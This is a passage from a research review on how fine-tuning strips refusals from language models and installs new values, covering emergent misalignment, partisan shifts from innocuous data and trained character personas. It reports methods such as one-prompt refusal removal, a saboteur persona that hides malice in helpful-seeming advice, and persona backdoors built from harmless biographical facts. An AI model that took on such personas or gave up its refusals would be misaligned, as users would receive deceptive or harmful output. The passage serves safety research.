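Some of the "harmful" compliance behind the 93% figure is advice that many people would be glad to have, because the 44 categories include medical, legal and financial advice as well as terrorism and violent crime. An automated judge decided what counted as compliance, and the result depended heavily on the test. The same model reached only 46%, up from zero, on StrongREJECT, which was designed to discount answers that comply without giving anything useful. One plausible reading is that the training removed most refusals but many of the answers were not much use.

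The models were also small. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from a model six times the size of the largest one Microsoft tested, but they used OpenAI's own training systems and did not try using only a few examples. It is therefore still unknown whether one prompt would be enough for a much larger model. If larger models need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, as Solaiman and Dennison predicted, size may offer little protection.

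Russinovich and colleagues also tried the approach on an image generator, with less success. Training on prompts from one category of harmful image raised the share of harmful images in that category from 56% to nearly 90%, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on other categories. They suggest that a language model already has the relevant abilities and that removing its refusals exposes them, whereas an image generator may never have learned to draw some of the forbidden things, or may have partly lost the ability in safety training. If they are right, the result was weaker because training had to add a capability rather than just remove a refusal.

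### Losing refusals by accident

A developer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, made both models more compliant with harmful requests, though much less so than fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

Newer models have the same problem. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instructions usually weakened refusals, while mathematics and medical questions usually did not. Versions trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by as much as 26 points, so a developer who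 finds one version safe can infer only a little about the next.

How easily fine-tuning removes refusals seems to depend on how the developer first trained them. In an experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers used a small adapter to add safety behaviour to a model whose refusals had been removed. Fine-tuning that model on 400 harmless conversations raised its harm score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the same fine-tuning left Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct at 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training easily overrides a small update. Resistance to harmless data is a weak test, though, and fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo Llama 2's extensive safety training.

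How closely the new data resemble the original safety data also matters. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained copies of Llama 2 on different parts of one dataset, then fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. Harmful answers were up to 10.33 percentage points more common when the safety data resembled the later training data. They conclude that developers should keep their safety data private, which would conflict with the practice of projects such as Olmo 3 that publish everything.

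Microsoft still maintains that alignment meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments. Based on its own study, it advises teams to repeat their safety tests whenever they adapt a model.

### Whether an altered model still recognises harm

One of Microsoft's results makes the distinction between removing refusals and replacing values less clear. Russinovich and colleagues asked a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to rate 100 requests from the 44-category test on a scale from 0 (completely harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). After the one-prompt training, the mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests received a lower rating. Ratings fell across categories, and the researchers think the training may have changed the model's general notion of harm.

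The lower ratings could mean that the model's judgement of harm had changed, or that it had only learned to play harm down. A general drift towards lower numbers could also explain part of the drop. Ratings of harmless requests would have helped to rule that out, but all the requests came from a test of harmful ones.

Researchers can partly overcome this problem by examining the network's internal activity. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one pattern of activity that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse it. To check that the two differ, they strengthened one pattern or the other while asking models whether a request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern made models call harmless requests harmful. Models generally didn't change their answer about harm when the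 refusal pattern was strengthened, even though this could make them refuse a harmless request. Training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness pattern.

Cao and colleagues found much the same after harmless fine-tuning. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. It still separated the two almost perfectly using activity at the end of the request, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the two had become harder to tell apart, especially in the versions that had lost the most refusals. The models apparently still represented the harm, but it had less influence on how they began their answers. The classifier was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources,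 and Cao and colleagues caution that a model may not use all the information a classifier can detect in its activity.

This is limited evidence that only reporting has changed, because a model could register harm and still give it no weight.

Cao and colleagues point out that base models separate harmful from harmless requests before any alignment training. The surviving signal may therefore be knowledge of what people consider harmful, which a model with quite different values would also need.

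Moral judgement is a slightly more direct test. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed refusals from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and its score on moral judgements barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. Refusal in that model depended on a narrow signal of harm and used little of the broader moral content that the judgements drew on. Refusal in a Llama model used more of that content, so removing refusals there could plausibly damage moral judgement more.

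If values are defined by behaviour, a harm rating is something the model endorses, so lower ratings are a change in values whatever happens inside the network. The persona account would predict some change of this kind, since a character who helps with any request probably sees less harm in those requests. But the change was moderate, and the evidence is one model's answers to one question. Song and colleagues' work on questionnaires also gives reason to doubt that such answers predict conduct. It would be stronger evidence if the altered model stopped mentioning risks when people asked it for everyday advice.

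Some evidence suggests that removing refusals also affects ordinary tasks. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two models with publicly available versions whose refusals had been removed, using 21,600 predictions of whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task, but the altered versions predicted a rise more often, by 7.4 percentage points in one model family and 12.2 in the other. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell slightly in the other, so a simple loss of inhibition is unlikely to explain the changes. The added optimism was unintended and is not a moral value, but it shows that removing refusals can change a model's advice on a subject unrelated to harm.

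### Hard cases

A model that complies with every request but never volunteers harm, and otherwise behaves as before, has lost its refusals and kept the rest of its values. In practice, it may also have become strongly deferential to the user. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) reports interviews in which models without refusals tended to describe themselves as tools and to trust the user's autonomy. One answered that "the responsibility for the act lies with you". The scenarios were hypothetical and the quotations were selected, so they are weak evidence of how such models usually behave. Deference can itself be a value. If the model also stopped pointing out flaws in a user's business plan, more than its refusals would have changed.

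Political censorship is harder to classify. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 declines some questions about Chinese politics, and the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer them. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a dataset of 40,000 prompts, far more than a few-example method uses. The retrained model, R1-1776, kept its reasoning ability. For questions that the original model declined, this is clearly refusal removal, even though refusals are not always there to prevent harm.

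DeepSeek-R1 also leaves relevant information out of the answers it does give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the model's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained many more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. Training the model to include this information changes answers it was already willing to give, which is a change in values on those topics, though a narrow one. Perplexity's stated aim was factual answers without ideological filtering. It succeeded if the new answers report the disputed facts without taking a side, which a count of refusals can't measure. A clear case of value replacement would be a model that began to criticise the Chinese government in answers on unrelated topics, such as cooking.

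Adapting a model to another culture's norms can mean removing refusals or replacing values, depending on the question. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared the responses of 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a sensitive question, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. These matched local opinion better than the models' answers to questions they didn't refuse, scoring 0.718 compared with 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap is small, and the two scores cover different questions.

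Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 most sensitive questions as cases where a refusal held back a fairly accurate answer. Removing refusals might be enough for those. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily, but their answers differed from local opinion. The researchers expect that only training on data from the region would change those answers.

A model that matches a survey perfectly might only know what people in Algeria or Iran tend to say. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to answer survey questions as people of a given country, age, sex and education. They then fine-tuned a Polish model on the five groups it imitated worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. This reduced its mismatch with the survey by 16.8% and improved its imitation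 of all five groups. However, the errors partly moved elsewhere, and the groups it imitated worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. The training made the model better at imitating certain people when asked to. It would count as value replacement only if the model also began to base its advice on those people's values when nobody had mentioned a country. It would then count even if those people welcomed the change.

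## Installing different values with small datasets

Several research groups have changed the values a model expresses in conversations where nobody asks it to play a role. Some chose the new values and trained the model on them directly. Others trained it on something much narrower, such as taste in music, and found that its opinions had also changed on subjects absent from the training data.

### Writing a character and training it in

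In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first public version of the character training that leading companies use on their assistants. They gave each of three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas. Most, such as the sarcastic, poetic and over-apologetic ones, mainly affect the model's manner. Three are more directly about values. One puts the flourishing of humanity first, one loves all living beings, and one is a saboteur that hides malice in apparently helpful advice.

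The same three-stage pipeline produced all of them. First, a person writes a constitution of about ten first-person statements of character. A larger model then reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts as it normally would. Preference training teaches the model in training to favour the in-character answers. In the last stage, the partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts.

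The method expanded ten statements into 12,000 training texts for each model and persona, in addition to the preference pairs. With that many training examples, this is not a few-example method, but it may require less human writing than PALMS, for which a writer composed 80 full answers. The researchers wrote the statements and several sample prompts for each, and another model wrote more prompts in the same style. They also revised the constitutions after testing early versions, so the method still required some skilled work. Many of the other prompts came from LIMA, the dataset Zhou and colleagues collected to train a helpful assistant, and were used for both the saboteur and the loving persona.

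Maiya and colleagues used the models' behavior, rather than their self-descriptions, to measure what had changed. They offered a model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then inferred the choice from the model's reply to an ordinary user message. The researchers used 25,000 such replies to score each trait, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The loving and flourishing constitutions made traits such as arrogance less common. The saboteur's constitution had roughly the opposite effect, making the model more argumentative and less remorseful.

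The constitutions described only the traits the researchers wanted, but opposing traits also became rarer, which suggests that the models learned a general character and not just the listed traits. The three models also became more alike, with the average rank correlation between their trait scores rising from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

These results are better evidence about manner than about values. Many of the traits are ones like "pedantic" or "supportive", and the judge was the same model that wrote the in-character answers, so it may have been good at spotting its own style. The trait scores don't measure what the saboteur would recommend in a moral dilemma. In one of the paper's examples, five retrained Llama models all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own manner. Retraining can evidently change a model's character while leaving its refusals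 in place. Much of a model's character can also remain after its refusals are removed.

Training a model on a benign persona usually reduced its general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama model scored 67.4% before training, 65.3% with the loving persona and 53.9% with the saboteur persona. The saboteur's constitution includes instructions to mislead people, so the scores alone can't show whether its wrong answers came from the persona or from lost knowledge.

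Some characters also carry over to new subjects more easily than others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on in-character answers about a single subject and then tested on others, including health, careers and car maintenance. It reports that an evil character carried over, but much more weakly than a sycophantic character or one that made things up.

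### Partisan answers on one topic

Researchers had already changed models' political opinions with plain questions and answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics, such as guns and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2-7B and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5. Each training set had about 1,000 answers, all on one topic and all leaning the same way. To keep the topics separate, they removed training questions that also touched on any of the other five.

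GPT-4 labelled the trained models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and a model's score on a topic was the average of its labels. Both models started to the left on most topics. After training, they mostly moved in the intended direction on both the training topic and the others, and some of the rightward shifts came close to the maximum of 2. For example, training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly to the right on science.

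The team also trained Llama-2-7B on different numbers of answers about gender and sexuality. A hundred left-leaning answers brought its scores on the economy and race close to −1, and moved its immigration score from roughly neutral to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers had a large effect on the economy and race scores but almost none on the immigration score, which moved only with more data. When the team mixed 1,000 partisan answers into 52,000 ordinary instructions, a share of about 2%, the model's opinions still shifted substantially.

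GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it might have been responding to its own phrasing. Chen and colleagues checked this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 propositions written by people, and found shifts in the same directions. The spread from one topic to another is not very surprising, because opinions on guns, race and immigration tend to go together in American politics, and a model trained on American text has presumably learned this.

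### Politics from economics, music and food

A change in values is more surprising when the training data contain hardly any politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on sets of 50 to 200 answers about economics, musical taste, food safety and workplace matters. The answers were factually defensible, except in one deliberately false set, and all the sets passed OpenAI's screening of training data.

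The economics sets have the best controls. A Claude model answered the same 200 technical questions in three ways, one market-oriented, one more concerned with market failure and inequality, and one balanced like a textbook. All three sets are in dry academic prose and mention no parties or politicians. The researchers trained a separate model on each set, then had a judge model score its answers on ten subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice and medicine, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The market-oriented set moved the average score 0.186 to the right, and the set more concerned with market failure and inequality moved it 0.168 to the left. Answers on some everyday topics, such as holidays and food, also shifted, while answers to control questions about things like jigsaw puzzles barely moved. Three other judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gave nearly the same results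 on the same answers.

The two music sets each contained 100 short answers, one favouring country music and the other pop, indie and hip-hop. To see whether the effect reached beyond American politics, the researchers used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters to parties by their views on 38 policies. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, at 86%, and agreed 24% with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament. The model trained on the country-music answers agreed 89% with the AfD. Song and colleagues' work is a reason to distrust questionnaires on their own, but these models' open-ended answers shifted in the same direction.

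Graham and colleagues also tested for extreme views, using 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-right views and 85 for hard-left ones. In another 40 prompts, the user described a dangerous belief or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and the judge scored how firmly the model pushed back. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts | Pushback against dangerous beliefs |
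|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Music, country | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Music, pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Food safety, accurate and scientific in tone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Food safety, accurate with a wellness tone | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
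| Food safety, deliberately false | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The balanced economics model scored 0.28 on right-wing prompts, the same as the right-leaning model, so a right-leaning stance in the training data can't have caused the rise shown in this table. The balanced model even ended up slightly further right on the Political Compass than the right-leaning model. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics is itself to the right of GPT-4.1, which starts well to the left. That could explain the direction of the model's opinions, but it explains the extremity scores less naturally, because the balanced model's score also doubled on left-wing prompts, and the right-leaning model scored higher on left-wing prompts than on right-wing ones.

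Many of the prompts were leading questions, and the trained models may have become more willing to go along with them. If so, part of the increase is closer to refusal removal than to value replacement. The left-leaning economics model and the country-music model are better evidence of changed values. The economics model scored well above the balanced control on left-wing prompts and below it on right-wing ones, and the country-music model scored more than twice as high on right-wing prompts as the other music model. Extreme output also occurred without leading questions. In slides for a 2026 workshop, Graham and colleagues report that one model gave extreme output in response to a very benign prompt 28% of the time.

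The food-safety datasets help separate the effect of tone from the effect of accuracy. Training on accurate answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine lowered pushback from 0.74 to 0.58, so tone alone made the model less likely to contradict someone with a dangerous belief. On a scale from scientific to credulous, the wellness model also moved 0.48 toward credulous about health. But it moved 0.27 on the neutral control questions too, and the judge was probably responding partly to style there.

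An ordinary test of ability would not reveal these changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model scored within one percentage point of the original except the one trained on false claims about food, which scored 16.2 points lower.

Data that a business might use had similar effects. About 50 answers on workplace policy that emphasised diversity and inclusion moved the model's opinions on other subjects 90% as far left as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. A set of 62 practical finance questions had roughly three-quarters of the effect of the academic economics sets. The researchers also tried answers published by think tanks, to check whether the effect depended on AI-written text. The share of strongly extreme replies rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on 147 answers from right-leaning think tanks, and to 5.1% after training on 92 answers from left-leaning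 ones. These sets were openly political, so they are weaker evidence of how far a narrow stance can spread.

Solaiman and Dennison could not compare fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt, but Graham and colleagues could with GPT-4.1. They put five of the training answers into the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on every topic. On economics questions, this achieved most of the effect of fine-tuning, with shifts of −0.21 for the right-leaning answers (−0.26 with fine-tuning) and +0.17 for the left-leaning ones (+0.24 with fine-tuning).

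On other subjects, the right-leaning prompt changed opinions very little, so nearly all of the rightward shift depended on fine-tuning. The left-leaning prompt moved opinions by roughly 0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 after fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because the prompts used five examples and fine-tuning used 200, but it suggests that prompting could be a cheap way for a business to preview how a dataset might shift a model's opinions.

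The results for open weights are much weaker. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the right-leaning economics answers produced a shift of −0.04 and the left-leaning ones +0.09. The balanced answers produced −0.06, a larger shift to the right than the right-leaning answers did. These results are reasonable evidence that a left-leaning stance spread to other topics in this model, but not that a right-leaning one did.

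### A dictator's biography in harmless pieces

A model can also take on a particular person's values when its training data match that person. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical facts that fit a dictator's life. Each fact was harmless by itself, yet the model adopted the dictator's persona. The model trained on archaic bird names also comes from this paper.

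The persona-selection explanation fits this result well. Each fact fits many people, but very few people fit all 90, so the evidence for one persona adds up quickly. No example has to express a value, because the model adopts the persona's values along with its identity. Companies that screen training data one example at a time would struggle to catch this, since the harm comes only from the combination. The approach presumably works only for people whose lives and opinions the model learned about in pretraining.

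### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, which is more examples than a few-example method uses. When given questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model generated suggestions to make money through violence and arguments for eradicating humanity.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to incorrect answers in eight subjects, from legal advice to car maintenance, again with 6,000 examples each. Incorrect answers in all eight subjects caused broad misalignment, but correct answers in the same subjects did not. The researchers defined misalignment as malicious intent towards people or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Subtly wrong advice caused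 slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Betley and colleagues argued that these models differ from models that merely comply with harmful requests, though both can produce harmful text. Wang and colleagues tested the distinction on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. That version already complied with harmful requests, but only 7% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and only in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. Since it had complied with harmful requests from the start, compliance could not have caused the change.

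Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, choosing datasets with at least 4,000 examples so that a weak result would be less likely to reflect a shortage of data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, excluding questions on the same subject as the training data.

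Some behaviours were already common before training, so the researchers measured each increase as a share of the room that was left:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour at every opportunity. The controls scored close to 0. The two Gemma 3 models averaged about 0.22 across all behaviours, but their refusal rates rose by 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Measuring only refusals would have made these models look slightly safer than before.

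Some models were much more susceptible than others. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. The two newest models were the least affected, which might mean that developers have become better at preventing the problem. However, the adapters could not reach part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which may instead explain its low score. Gemma 4 still scored 0.425 for deception, although deception was common in all the models before training. Each result comes from a single training run.

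Whether emergent misalignment amounts to value replacement depends partly on how evenly it spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it stays close to its training data. They tested six open-weight models on 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully, and measured each prompt's distance from the training data using the original models' internal activity. Prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice.

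The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They reject the persona explanation, partly because malice and distance showed no relation in models that had only been told to act evil.

That argument is not decisive, because a fine-tuned model might adopt a persona more strongly in some contexts than in others, whereas an instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation. The results still count against the idea that training on bad advice makes a model uniformly malicious. If the model is less malicious on unfamiliar subjects, the training has only partly replaced its values.

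How much of a trait carries over may be fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open-weight models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject).

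Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects, but they were similar for most of the models. Changing how long or how strongly the researchers trained a model mostly moved it along the same line, so reducing the spread also weakened the intended behaviour. Restricting training to the later layers did reduce the spread of unsafe answers.

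The rate of sycophancy was about the same on new subjects as on the trained one. Unsafe advice spread less readily to them, which agrees with the weaker transfer of the evil character in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results for a model they had left out of the calculation, the median R² (1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

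Other results suggest that emergent misalignment is fragile. Wang and colleagues found that when they used natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also completely reversed the effect of training on insecure code with 200 benign examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again.

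### Intended changes and side effects

Maiya and colleagues intended every persona they trained, including the saboteur. Chen and colleagues set out to change models' opinions on the training topic and tested whether their opinions on other topics would also change. The malice in emergent misalignment was an unexpected side effect of training on bad code or advice. A company that used Graham and colleagues' workplace data to train a personnel assistant would change its politics by accident, while someone who had read the paper could use the same data to do so deliberately.

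Relying on side effects is a clumsy way to install a chosen set of values, because the data tend to produce a particular sort of person rather than a consistent doctrine. One of Graham and colleagues' models, trained to be snobbish about classical music, moved to the right on some subjects and to the left on the environment. Their right-leaning economics model would engage with racist pseudoscience if the question sounded academic, but resisted conspiracy theories. A written constitution gives the developer more control but requires generating far more training data.

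Three of these lines of research allow a comparison between models that companies hold and models with open weights.

| Training data | Model held by a company | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan answers on one topic | GPT-3.5: larger shifts | Llama-2-7B: smaller shifts, mostly in the same directions |
| Right-leaning economics | GPT-4.1: −0.186 | Gemma 3 12B: −0.04 |
| Left-leaning economics | GPT-4.1: +0.168 | Gemma 3 12B: +0.09 |
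| Insecure code | GPT-4o: broad misalignment | Eight models: an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight test questions |

In each case the effect was stronger in the company's model. The zero for insecure code partly reflects which questions the researchers asked, since Domingues and colleagues found that the same training increased discrimination by an average of 0.18. Size may also matter, since the open-weight models in the political experiments were small and Chen and colleagues found that larger models were easier to shift. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and emergent misalignment, although their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the second most susceptible of the eight. The modest results on Llama-2-7B and Gemma 3 are therefore weak evidence that a large open-weight model would be hard to shift. Someone who has the weights can also keep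 adding data until the change is big enough, with no company checking the examples.

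## How deep and how lasting the installed values are

Adding more data can make a shift in a model's opinions larger, but a large shift can still be shallow. A model might talk like a convinced partisan in conversation but behave as before everywhere else, in which case it would have learned a new way of speaking and hardly any new values. Four tests help to distinguish a change in values from a change in speech.

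| Test | What happens if the change is shallow |
|---|---|
| Transfer to unrelated topics | It appears only on subjects close to the training data |
| Transfer from chat to acting with tools | It appears in conversation but fades when the model works as an agent, for example by sending emails or running code |
| Survival under contrary prompts | It disappears when the model's instructions describe a different character |
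| Survival under further training | It disappears when someone trains the model on something else |

The values that developers install do not pass all four tests either. Ten examples were enough to undo years of work on refusals, so a model with replaced values should be compared with the original model.

### Transfer to unrelated topics

Training on answers about music changed GPT-4.1's answers about politics, so some changes that take little training pass the first test, at least in part. A trait's rate on new subjects also follows its rate on trained subjects fairly regularly. Mukherjee and colleagues (November 2026) fitted a line between the two rates on a transformed scale, pooling all five models, and found an R² of at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of subjects.

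The slope of that line measures breadth. Suppose a model's rate of unsafe answers to medical questions, the subject it was trained on, rises from 50% to 84%, and its rate on do-it-yourself questions started at 16%. The team found a slope of 0.63 when it trained only the earliest layers, which would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 36%. Training only the last layers gave a slope of 0.37, which would raise it to about 26%.

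Sycophancy spread more readily than unsafe advice, whichever layers the team trained. Sycophancy is closer to a manner than unsafe advice is, so small-scale training may change manner more readily than values, though two traits are too few to be sure. There are also exceptions, because unsafe advice sometimes spread between domains too. From extreme sports to medicine, its slope was 0.16 in Olmo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other models.

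Manner and values can be hard to separate, however. *Side Effects of Character Training* describes a test of the eleven characters that Maiya and colleagues had trained into Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered moral dilemmas, and other models judged which of two answers better fitted a given constitution. Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 points, on a scale like that of chess ratings. But the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the saboteur's constitution, more than the 115 that the saboteur model gained.

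Prompting the original model to be sarcastic did not have this effect, apparently because the judges treated the prompted sarcasm as an obvious act. Training the model on sarcasm, which looks like a tone of voice, had changed how it handled moral dilemmas. The scores are rough because the judges included the trained models themselves, and a model trained to mislead people may judge poorly.

A model's preferences in making decisions are a better test of its values than its tone. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports an attempt to train models to avoid risk when money was at stake. In the Gemma models, the preference carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, and more weakly to decisions about saving lives or another user's money. Other model families were much harder to train this way, although they could all play the same cautious character when prompted.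 The training also unintentionally made models more inclined to favour immediate rewards.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

The method used to update the weights can also affect how far a change spreads. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either a low-rank adapter or full fine-tuning. With the adapter, 3.41% of the model's answers to eight unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning. The latter rate was not clearly different from the result of training on secure code. The adapter produced the broad effect in four of five repeated runs.

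Smaller adapters spread the misalignment further, with a rate of 10.4% for the smallest adapter and 1.3% for the largest. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so training strengthens a malicious persona already in the model that happens to write bad code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without the persona.

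One experiment tested whether the persona caused the misalignment by adding its associated pattern of internal activity to a related model that shared only the pretraining. About 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random pattern.

Adapters, the cheapest way to train a model, are not always the most likely to change its character. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, while adapters trained on insecure code had almost no broad effect on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model. These results may explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found similar slopes for adapters and full fine-tuning, since they used openly unsafe advice and models with at most 14 billion parameters.

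A misalignment rate of 3.41% also falls far short of a new set of values, because nearly 97% of the answers were not classed as misaligned. Such rates also depend on how they are measured. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which the same answers gave substantially different rates under different judges or thresholds. Drake and Eberstadt used one judge throughout, so their comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the rates themselves.

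Some of what looks like a change of values may be a loss of stability. A model that gives a different answer each time has lost some of its old values without clearly gaining new ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested this by repeatedly putting the same questions to models playing an assigned persona. Training on insecure code reduced the consistency of the answers by 75% on average, but training on secure code also reduced it by 60%. In GPT-4o, though, large swings appeared almost only after training on insecure code. Its ratings of the same item varied by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after that training, in two cases after training on secure code, and in none before.

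### From conversation to action

Maiya and colleagues trained and tested their characters in conversation. In a later experiment, researchers gave ten of the eleven characters, in all three models, a task and simulated tools, and let them work until they sent an email. The researchers then ran the emails through a classifier trained to recognise each character from its chat replies. The classifier's score, which combines how many of a character's texts it finds with how often its guesses are right, was between 0.86 and 0.94 for chat and between 0.29 and 0.55 for the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09, so the characters were weaker in the emails but still present.

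Models given only the preference training scored 0.18 to 0.26 on the emails, so the self-reflection stage that followed made the character carry over better.

The drop may exaggerate the problem. An assistant usually writes an email on someone else's behalf, and a poetic character that drops the poetry in a business message arguably behaves sensibly. Comparing these emails with emails written in an ordinary chat would help separate the effects of the genre and the tools. The experiment also measured only prose, and a model's values as an agent would show more clearly in its choice and use of tools. The saboteur was the only character left out, because the researchers did not have access to that model, so it is unknown whether it would sabotage a task.

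Good values installed by fine-tuning can also fail to carry over to other settings. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which fine-tuning to correct a misaligned model worked only in chat-like settings.

Heavier training seems to work better. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which 5% of a model's reinforcement learning rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training. One of those tests measured deception in tool use, although the added training had not covered good behaviour with tools.

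The model refused 16.1 percentage points more often on that test, but it also did better on the questions that both models answered. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the reward mattered more than the subjects the training covered.

### Contrary prompts

The easiest way to challenge a trained character is to request a different one in the system prompt, the general instructions placed before a conversation. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, before and after training it to accept harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model accepted.

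| | No system prompt | Told to refuse | Told to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
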